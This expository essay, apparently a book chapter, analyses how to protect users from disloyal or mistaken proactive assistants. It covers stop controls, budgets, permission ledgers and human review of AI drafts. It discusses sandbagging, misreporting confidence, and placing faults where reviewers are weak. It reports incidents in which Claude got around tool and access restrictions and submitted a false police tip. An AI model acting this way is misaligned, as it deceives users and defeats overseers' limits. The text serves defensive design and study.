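LookOut's manual mode went further. If the operating system enforces this mode, the assistant does nothing until the user calls it, so the user doesn't have to notice it acting and stop it. The user loses the unrequested offers that Horvitz wanted to make possible, and may miss some useful appointments. That may be a good tradeoff when the assistant's loyalty is in doubt. But the mode protects the user only until they call the assistant, because a sponsored assistant can still suggest the sponsor's restaurant when asked about lunch.

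Even a well-timed stop doesn't undo an agent's earlier actions. An agent that deletes one email every second could delete 35 more between OpenAI's decision to stop it and the latest moment its output could end. Cutting off the model's output also might not end a program the agent had already started. LookOut's user could stop the assistant and then delete a draft appointment it had left behind, but stopping it would not recall an invitation it had already emailed.

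## Limiting the damage of wrong or self-serving actions

Stopping an assistant can't recall an invitation it has already sent, so the user also needs limits on what it can do before anyone stops it. Principle 7 calls for designers to limit the harm from wrong guesses. Principle 8 calls for the assistant to offer a less precise service when it is less certain, because a small step toward the user's goal can be worth more than a larger one that the user has to undo.

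Principle 7 limits the harm from a bad action, while Principle 8 depends on the assistant to estimate its own uncertainty. LookOut followed both at once, and a designer who trusts the assistant has little reason to separate them.

### How LookOut kept mistakes cheap

When LookOut couldn't find a definite day and hour in a message, it opened the calendar at the day, week or month that best fitted the text. Horvitz considered this better than making a poor guess.

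Suppose that opening the calendar at the correct day saves the user 10 seconds. Opening it at the wrong day costs 15 seconds, because the user has to notice the mistake and go back. Showing the whole week saves 6 seconds whichever day is correct. If q is the probability that LookOut has the right day, the average saving from showing that day is:

10q − 15(1 − q) = 25q − 15 seconds

This exceeds 6 seconds only if q is above 21/25, or 0.84. At a q of 0.5, showing the day wastes 2.5 seconds on average. Compared with showing the day, showing the week saves 4 seconds less if LookOut's guess is right and 21 seconds more if it is wrong. The threshold for q should be even higher if the user might not notice the mistake, since someone who saves a Friday lunch under Thursday loses more than 15 seconds.

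When LookOut did find a day and an hour, it filled in an appointment but left the user to save it, so after a wrong guess the user only had to correct or close a window. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew, so an unwanted question distracted the user for only a few seconds. Both methods reduced the harm of bad guesses without making the guesses more accurate.

They would also limit the harm from the restaurant chain's version of LookOut. Suppose a colleague suggests lunch "sometime next week" and the program fills in Tuesday at the chain's station branch. As long as the entry is only a draft, the user can delete it as easily as an accidental error, without finding out why the program chose that branch.

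However, LookOut left its entries unsaved because its designers wrote it that way. Horvitz describes nothing in Outlook that would have prevented LookOut from saving them. To work against the restaurant chain, the limit would have to be in the calendar software, which could refuse to save an assistant's entry until the user clicked.

### How sure is the assistant?

Principle 8 is easier to abuse. In the calendar example, LookOut shows a single day if q is above 0.84. If the chain's program estimates q at 0.5 but reports 0.9, it can fill in its preferred day while appearing to follow the rule. The user then loses 2.5 seconds on average instead of saving 6.

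The program could also claim to know less than it does. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest lunch nearby, and the program knows that a rival café has it. It could reply that prices vary and list several places, with the chain's branch at the top. An honest assistant that didn't know the prices might give the same response, which would be consistent with Principle 8.

Even without a sponsor, a language model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to its accuracy. Models are often overconfident, and the figure they give can change with the wording of the question. Their confidence is also less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Tang and colleagues list a similar weakness in systems trained to predict when people need help, whose probabilities become less accurate when conditions change. They argue that a proactive assistant needs well-calibrated probabilities to estimate the risk of severe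 harm and decide whether to wait.

One of the checks they recommend is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the chain's program states 0.9 when its actual estimate is 0.5, it scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.41, compared with 0.25 if it had stated 0.5.

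The Brier score also penalizes the evasion described earlier, in which an assistant reports 0.7 for every message whose real probability is between 0.4 and 1. Its reports are right on average, but its score on those messages is 0.21, which is worse than the 0.18 of an assistant that reports each probability honestly. An auditor would still need an independent estimate to know that 0.18 was achievable.

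An assistant that hides what it knows is harder to catch. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and in tests some models have done it when the prompt gave them a reason to avoid a high score. Those tests don't show how often models do it in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, reports that the company's monitoring of one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, found no sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, though monitors would probably miss underperformance that looked like ordinary ignorance.

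A better test for a sponsored assistant is to ask it similar questions in which the sponsor has no stake. If it readily names the cheapest bookshop and pharmacy but becomes vague about the cheapest lunch, lack of knowledge is less likely to be the reason.

### A hundred five-dollar purchases

A limit on each action can be enforced whatever the assistant's objective is and still be too loose. Suppose an assistant makes 100 purchases while the user is away, and the user's bank blocks any purchase above $5. If the assistant makes random mistakes on 2 percent of the purchases, and each mistake wastes the full $5, the average loss is 100 × 0.02 × $5, or $10. The user might accept that loss to avoid making the purchases by hand.

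The calculation depends on the mistakes being random. An assistant that earned a commission on every sale could use all 100 purchases to buy things the user had no use for. It would never exceed the $5 limit, and the user would lose $500.

An honest assistant can also cost a user far more than $10 if its mistakes have a common cause. It might misread a setting at the start and get every purchase wrong. If this happened to 2 percent of users and the rest had no errors, the average loss would still be $10, but each affected user would lose $500.

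The user therefore needs a total budget as well as a limit per purchase. Suppose the bank could recognize wasted purchases and stopped the assistant once it had wasted $25. If a loyal assistant made independent mistakes on 2 percent of purchases, a batch of 100 would contain more than five mistakes less than 2 percent of the time. It would almost always finish, and a disloyal assistant could waste $25 instead of $500.

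A bank can see how much money leaves the account but not whether the user wanted what it bought, so a limit that doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty usually has to cover all spending, good and bad. If each purchase costs $5, a $25 budget runs out after five purchases, and the user has to review the purchases and renew the budget 19 times to complete the batch. With a $50 budget, the user renews it only nine times but can lose twice as much between reviews. Renewals protect the user only if the user checks what the assistant bought.

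A prepaid card is a simple way to enforce such a budget. The budget should cover everything the assistant can spend on the user's behalf. Otherwise, the assistant could start a second session and get another $25.

Tang and colleagues also combine limits on each action with cumulative budgets for interruptions, questions and lost privacy. But their budgets apply to expected amounts and give less weight to later ones. A limit on financial losses built the same way could allow large losses. An assistant with a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 would satisfy an expected-loss budget of $10. If each step counted 10 percent less than the one before, a loss of $1 at every step would never add up to more than $10, even if it continued for years.

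The mathematics they use to find the best policy also turns each budget into a penalty. An assistant can then exceed a budget if it expects a large enough benefit, so they warn that someone may need to check separately that the resulting policy stays within the budgets.

### Permission as a record

Under Horvitz's rule, the assistant acts when the probability that the user wants an action exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the cost of an unwanted action and B is the benefit of a wanted one. A large enough benefit or a high enough probability can therefore outweigh any finite cost, as long as B is above zero. For example, if C is 99 times B, the threshold is 0.99, and the assistant still acts when it is 99.5 percent sure.

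Treating permission as one more cost makes sense when a mistake would put a window in the wrong place. It is less suitable for reading private messages, where the user may want the assistant to ask however sure it is of the answer. Tang and colleagues object to the approach for this reason. In their model, the assistant first discards every action it has no permission to take, then compares the expected values of the rest.

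They call the record of permissions a ledger. Each permission covers particular objects, purposes and actions, and has an expiry date. A user might give an email assistant these two:

| Object | Purpose | Permitted action | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work mailbox | Scheduling | Read messages | Friday |
| Work calendar | Scheduling | Draft appointments | Friday |

Suppose a message then invites the user to a conference, and the assistant is 99.9 percent sure that they want to accept. Under Horvitz's rule, with C at 99 times B, it would send the acceptance. Under Tang and colleagues' rule it can't, because the ledger doesn't cover sending mail. It can draft an appointment, stay silent or ask for permission to reply.

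The ledger changes only when the user verifiably gives, changes or withdraws consent. The assistant can't treat behavior as permission. If the user has saved fifty drafts without editing them, the assistant may reasonably conclude that they would let it save the next one, but it still has to ask. This protects users from an assistant that honestly misreads them and from one that finds convenient evidence of consent.

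Tang and colleagues add a condition that limits the probability of severe harm. For example, an assistant might have to rule out any action with more than a 1 percent chance of losing over $100. Unlike the ledger, this condition relies on the assistant's own beliefs. It therefore has the same weakness as Principle 8, because an assistant that put the risk at 5 percent could report 0.5 percent and go ahead.

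The ledger protects the user from a disloyal assistant only if software other than the assistant keeps it and checks each action against it. An email service, for example, could refuse to send any mail that had no matching entry. Even then, the ledger doesn't limit how the assistant uses its permissions. If the restaurant chain's program had permission to draft lunch appointments, it could draft them all at the chain's branches. A narrow permission leaves less room for this than a general one to "manage my calendar".

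Tang and colleagues suggest dividing permissions into tiers for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments. An assistant with low confidence could then drop from acting to helping or asking. They also recommend previews, a record of changes that the user can undo, and commands that have no further effect when repeated, so that an assistant that lost its connection and tried again wouldn't book a second table.

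A reversible action can still do harm. A user can restore a deleted file, but may already have missed a deadline for sending it. Some actions only look reversible. Canceling a meeting, for example, doesn't make the guests forget the invitation. A disloyal assistant might leave its own changes out of the record, so the calendar or file system should keep the record instead.

### Claude on real websites

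Agents sometimes get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of case involving Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

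Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and said that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this from Anthropic on October 7. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

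Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the company found the cases in a review that began in July, and said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents.

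#### Restrictions with a way around them

A restriction that operates outside the model can still fail, as the link-shortening cases show. A shortened link forwards the reader to another address, so a tool that checks only the address it receives may not detect where the request will end up. Similarly, a total budget can fail if the assistant has access to a second card.

Disconnecting the evaluations from the internet removed all these routes, including any that Anthropic hadn't thought of. But somebody has to check that the connection is off. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in earlier cybersecurity tests, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorized access to real systems.

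Such behavior can matter even when it is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that, in monitoring, Claude Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. At just under that rate, ten million completions would include nearly 1,000 cases.

#### Was Claude pursuing its own goal?

The October cases don't establish that Claude had a divergent objective. Haiku's assignment was to invent tasks and perform them, and filling in a form is an obvious choice on a page that has one. The model may just have made a bad mistake by failing to see that a false tip could waste investigators' time.

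Error is a less convincing explanation when a model works around a restriction, because the restriction suggests that somebody didn't want the model to go further. The model may still have mistaken a deliberate rule for a technical fault. Or training may have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that the model came to value finishing above staying within limits, which would be a divergent objective. The model's actions fit both explanations.

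After the earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested whether better information would stop the behavior. According to its assessment of the incidents, it edited the record of one test to include stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, although it noted that real harm was now more likely. This is better evidence of divergence than anything in the October cases, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may still have thought a simulation was more likely than a real target.

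Anthropic also found that the models in those incidents did nothing but try to solve the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company similarly reports that the model is willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but says it does not believe the model has "dangerous coherent goals".

To decide how to change Claude's training, Anthropic needs to know why Claude submitted the tip. The reason made little difference to the police, because the tip was labeled as spam and nobody forwarded it, so the false lead never reached investigators.

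### What strict limits cost

Anthropic's suspension leaves the company with less opportunity to study how its models behave on live websites, where they had misbehaved. Users who impose strict limits on an assistant lose something too.

In the earlier example, the user gets messages with goal probabilities spread evenly between zero and one. For every 100 messages, an honest assistant that acts on those above 0.6 provides, on average, 32 wanted services and 8 unwanted ones. If the user raises the threshold to 0.9, those averages fall to 9.5 and 0.5. The user avoids 7.5 unwanted services but loses 22.5 wanted ones. The user can recover some of the lost services by doing the tasks by hand, which takes more work, or by letting the assistant ask, which means more interruptions.

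A rule that the assistant must always ask can also make the user worse off. In the earlier example of asking, an action the user wants is worth 1.0 if the assistant simply takes it and 0.85 if it asks first. At a goal probability of 0.95, acting is worth about 0.96 and asking about 0.85, so the rule loses the user 0.11. With the sponsored assistant, which acts too readily because of its bonus of 0.3, the rule saves the user at most 0.08 on any message. A user who gets many messages where the goal is nearly certain would be better off letting even the sponsored assistant open the calendar without asking.

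The comparison changes when an action could do serious harm, because strict limits on such actions take away the least help and users need them most. A loyal assistant would usually ask before emptying a bank account, even if it were 95 percent sure, so a rule that forces it to ask takes away very little help. A disloyal assistant might not ask without the rule, so the rule could prevent a large loss.

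This favors tiers of permission over a single strict setting. An assistant could open the calendar and draft appointments freely, but would need current permission to write to other people and new approval for each irreversible commitment. Requiring approval for only a few important actions also reduces the number of prompts, although the studies of permission prompts suggest that some people will approve even those without reading them.

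## Checking, correcting and completing the system's work

Even a tightly limited assistant produces drafts that someone has to judge. Under Principle 9, designers should assume users will often want to complete or refine its output, and should make this easy. Under Principle 1, they should automate where this gives the user real value beyond direct manipulation. Both principles depend on someone being able to compare the result with what the user would have produced by hand.

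### Why LookOut's drafts were easy to check

Users could check a draft appointment from LookOut in a few seconds, because the email and the calendar were both in view and they only had to compare a day, a time and a subject. LookOut hadn't written the email, so users were checking the draft against evidence the program didn't control. Correcting a wrong field took about as much work as filling it in by hand.

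The same check would help against the restaurant chain's version. If a colleague's message says "lunch on Tuesday" and the draft adds the chain's station branch, the user can see that the colleague never mentioned it.

Other kinds of output are harder to judge. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) treats helping users verify and understand a result as a separate design problem. People can often tell quickly whether a generated picture is what they wanted, but no general method can establish that an arbitrary program is correct. Generative models can also produce more than a user has time to evaluate.

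Close reading can't find every fault in a technical draft. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models reviewed short functions containing planted bugs. One function calculated the insurance premium for part of a year by always dividing by 365, although the industry convention was to use the actual number of days. The code looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the convention. Detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required, though each experiment used only five functions.

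Fluent writing makes checking harder too. In an experiment with 81 people, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found no significant difference between ratings of fluent false text and ratings of true text. Users are also more likely to defer to a system when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

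### Faults placed where review is weak

Suppose an assistant writes 100 drafts, of which 10 are faulty. A reviewer catches 80 percent of visible faults, such as a wrong date, and 20 percent of hidden ones, such as a missing condition. An honest assistant makes both kinds equally often, while a disloyal one makes only hidden faults:

| | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Visible faults missed | Hidden faults missed | Total missed |
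|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Disloyal assistant | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In a trial with the honest assistant, review would stop half of all faults. With the disloyal assistant it stops only a fifth, even though the reviewer is equally careful and the number of faulty drafts is the same. Average accuracy measured on honest errors therefore overstates how well review protects the user from a disloyal assistant.

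It can also lead a company to improve the wrong part of its review. If the reviewer learned to catch every visible fault, the number of faults that get past review would fall from five to four for the honest assistant but stay at eight for the disloyal one. If the reviewer instead caught 40 percent of hidden faults, up from 20 percent, the honest assistant's total would also fall to four, and the disloyal one's would fall to six.

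Penalties have the same weakness. Suppose a sponsor gains $10 from each self-serving fault that gets through and pays a penalty for each one the reviewer catches. Visible faults stop being profitable once the penalty exceeds $2.50, but hidden ones remain profitable until it reaches $40.

A system can do this without intending to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on rewards designed to imitate human approval. In one test, people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent.

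In a second test, the models wrote programs. The evaluators usually tried only a few simple test cases, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model made fewer of the common errors that people look for, and evaluators approved its wrong programs more often, by 18.3 percentage points. Both models are old and small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. But the training moved faults toward places where review was weak, without anyone asking for that.

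Using more reviewers catches more errors, but some can still get through. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A sponsor could exploit this by leaving out inconvenient facts, as some of the flight-booking models did with prices and sponsorship. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also take up a reviewer's time.

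### What people do with a draft

Human review can be very effective against ordinary mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that this checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

Doctors did worse in a simulation by Biro and colleagues, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians submitted 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately,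 although 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

These doctors only had to catch mistakes. In other experiments, researchers made the assistant favor one side of an issue. In the best-known early example, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

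Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them, and they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any. Even so, those whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it was good. Afterwards, 45 percent of them said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Only 10 percent of participants noticed a slant when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30 percent when it didn't.

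A larger study by some of the same researchers, published in March 2026, confirmed the effect on attitudes. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reports that 2,582 people took part, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the change.

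*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant presented. This resembles the one-sided product questions in Li's experiments, where an honest answer still led to the sponsor's product. An edit button lets users change the text on the screen, but it doesn't show them what a neutral assistant would have suggested.

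Writing a version by hand first may not solve this problem. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's own paragraph, notes or level of agreement, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 percent of the AI versions, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

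Readers who didn't know which version they had seen rated the writers as more confident and more politically extreme when AI had helped. Most writers said they wouldn't want to seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues warned another group of writers about such effects, but those writers edited no more often and liked the AI text just as much. Participants had little at stake, and people may edit more carefully when writing under their own name.

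The researchers reduced the distortion by generating several drafts and choosing the one predicted to best match the writer's position. This cut the increase in extremity by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. A company that trained its assistant to maximize acceptance would therefore have reason to keep the distortion, and the users' edits would do little to correct it.

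### Twice as much code to review

In software companies, reviewers usually examine a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told its developers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

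The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers responded to the extra load mostly by approving more changes without comment, much as people do with repeated permission prompts. But after controlling for the author, month and size of the change, AI-written pull requests still received about 9 percent more human comments than others and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to acceptance.

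The study found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is encouraging for faults that people notice soon after accepting a change, but He and colleagues caution that these measures do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

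A low number of reversals could even be misleading. In the earlier example, the reviewer misses one visible and four hidden faults from the honest assistant, and eight hidden faults from the disloyal one. If the company later notices every visible fault but no hidden ones, it reverses one of the honest assistant's changes and none of the disloyal one's, so the disloyal assistant looks better. Nothing in the study suggests that the company's coding tools were disloyal, but flat reversal rates couldn't rule it out.

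Open-source projects show a similar fall in human attention, though it depends on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans in AI-related projects reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the human review rate dropped below 30 percent.

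Reviewers also use AI to understand what they are reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent did so. This can save time and reveal mistakes. But a disloyal assistant that both writes and explains a change can leave the same thing out of the change and the explanation. The explanation should at least come from a system that the assistant's provider doesn't control.

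### Measuring added value

Principle 1 concerns whether automation is worth having. The user's net gain is the time the task would take by hand, minus the time spent reading, checking and correcting the draft, minus the harm from any additional faults that get through.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons answered 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery. Different surgeons either wrote each answer from scratch or edited a draft from GPT-4o. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method their colleagues had used.

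Writing an answer took 52 seconds on average, and editing a draft took 28. The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took about 50 seconds each, so editing them saved almost no time. Almost all the saving came from the 110 drafts they left unchanged, which must have averaged about 21 seconds each. These included some they didn't fully agree with. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it wasn't "completely wrong".

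The drafts still helped, since the raters judged the edited answers more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the handwritten ones. The handwritten answers were also shorter, about 90 characters compared with 335. A fair baseline therefore has to include the mistakes and omissions people make working by hand.

At these speeds, the drafts save about 40 minutes for every 100 answers. Suppose that each missed fault takes five minutes to fix and that handwritten answers have no faults. The net saving is then 15 minutes with the honest assistant's five missed faults and zero with the disloyal assistant's eight. A report from the provider that counted only writing time would show a saving of 40 minutes for both.

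A provider can also choose a measure that makes its system look better. Quartz (2026) reports on a study in which conversational coding assistants increased the lines of code developers wrote by 741 percent but the number of finished releases by only 20 percent. A company selling these assistants would prefer to report the first figure.

Users' impressions aren't reliable either. In an early-2025 trial by the research organization METR, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster, according to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 50 percent. METR's result is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people how fast they were.

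Results also vary between workplaces. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used 19.4 percent of the drafts an AI system wrote for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that received no response, so some of the drafts only gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves.

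Principle 1 still works when the system's objective differs from the user's, if users or an independent party measure the added value against a manual baseline. Users can then drop a service that doesn't help, whatever its objective. The principle fails if the system or its provider reports the value, because both may benefit from a favorable figure. Users can time themselves, but they can't count faults they don't notice, so the measurement also needs blind ratings, like those the eye surgeons' colleagues gave, from raters who know what a good answer should contain.

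### Doing the work by hand

A user who distrusts an assistant's drafts can fall back on direct manipulation. This limits the harm a disloyal assistant can do, since the user can stop using it whenever it becomes worse than working alone. But the user has to notice when that happens, and the manual controls have to still work well. A provider might neglect those controls if it earned more from the assistant.

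Working by hand doesn't remove every outside influence, since a shop can put sponsored products at the top of an ordinary search page. Giving up a good assistant can also mean getting much less done. If AI multiplies a developer's output by about 1.5, going back to manual work loses roughly a third of that output. According to O'Reilly, METR had to abandon the design of a follow-up trial because too many developers refused to take part unless they could use AI for all their tasks. If nobody is willing to work without the assistant, there is no manual baseline for comparison, and manual work is no longer a fallback.

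Users may also lose the skill they need to check, correct and complete the system's work. This is plausible, but the evidence is still thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* discusses the possible erosion of diagnostic reasoning and cites warnings from opinion papers and surveys.

There is better evidence that skill helps people resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. If relying on an assistant does erode skill, it will therefore weaken users' ability to check the assistant's work as well as their ability to work alone.

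Users can do some of the work by hand and leave the rest to the assistant. At the eye surgeons' speeds, writing ten of every 100 answers from scratch would take about four extra minutes. It would keep the surgeons in practice and, over several weeks, provide enough unassisted answers for a comparison. Ordinary software should pick the ten at random before the assistant drafts anything, because an assistant that chose them could give the surgeons the questions on which its own answers would look worst.

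Users can do a task themselves when mistakes in it would be hard to spot and serious if missed. A surgeon might let the assistant draft answers about parking and visiting hours, but personally write the instructions on when to stop a medicine. The surgeon would look at any draft the assistant made of those instructions only after writing their own, and could use it to check for anything they had forgotten.
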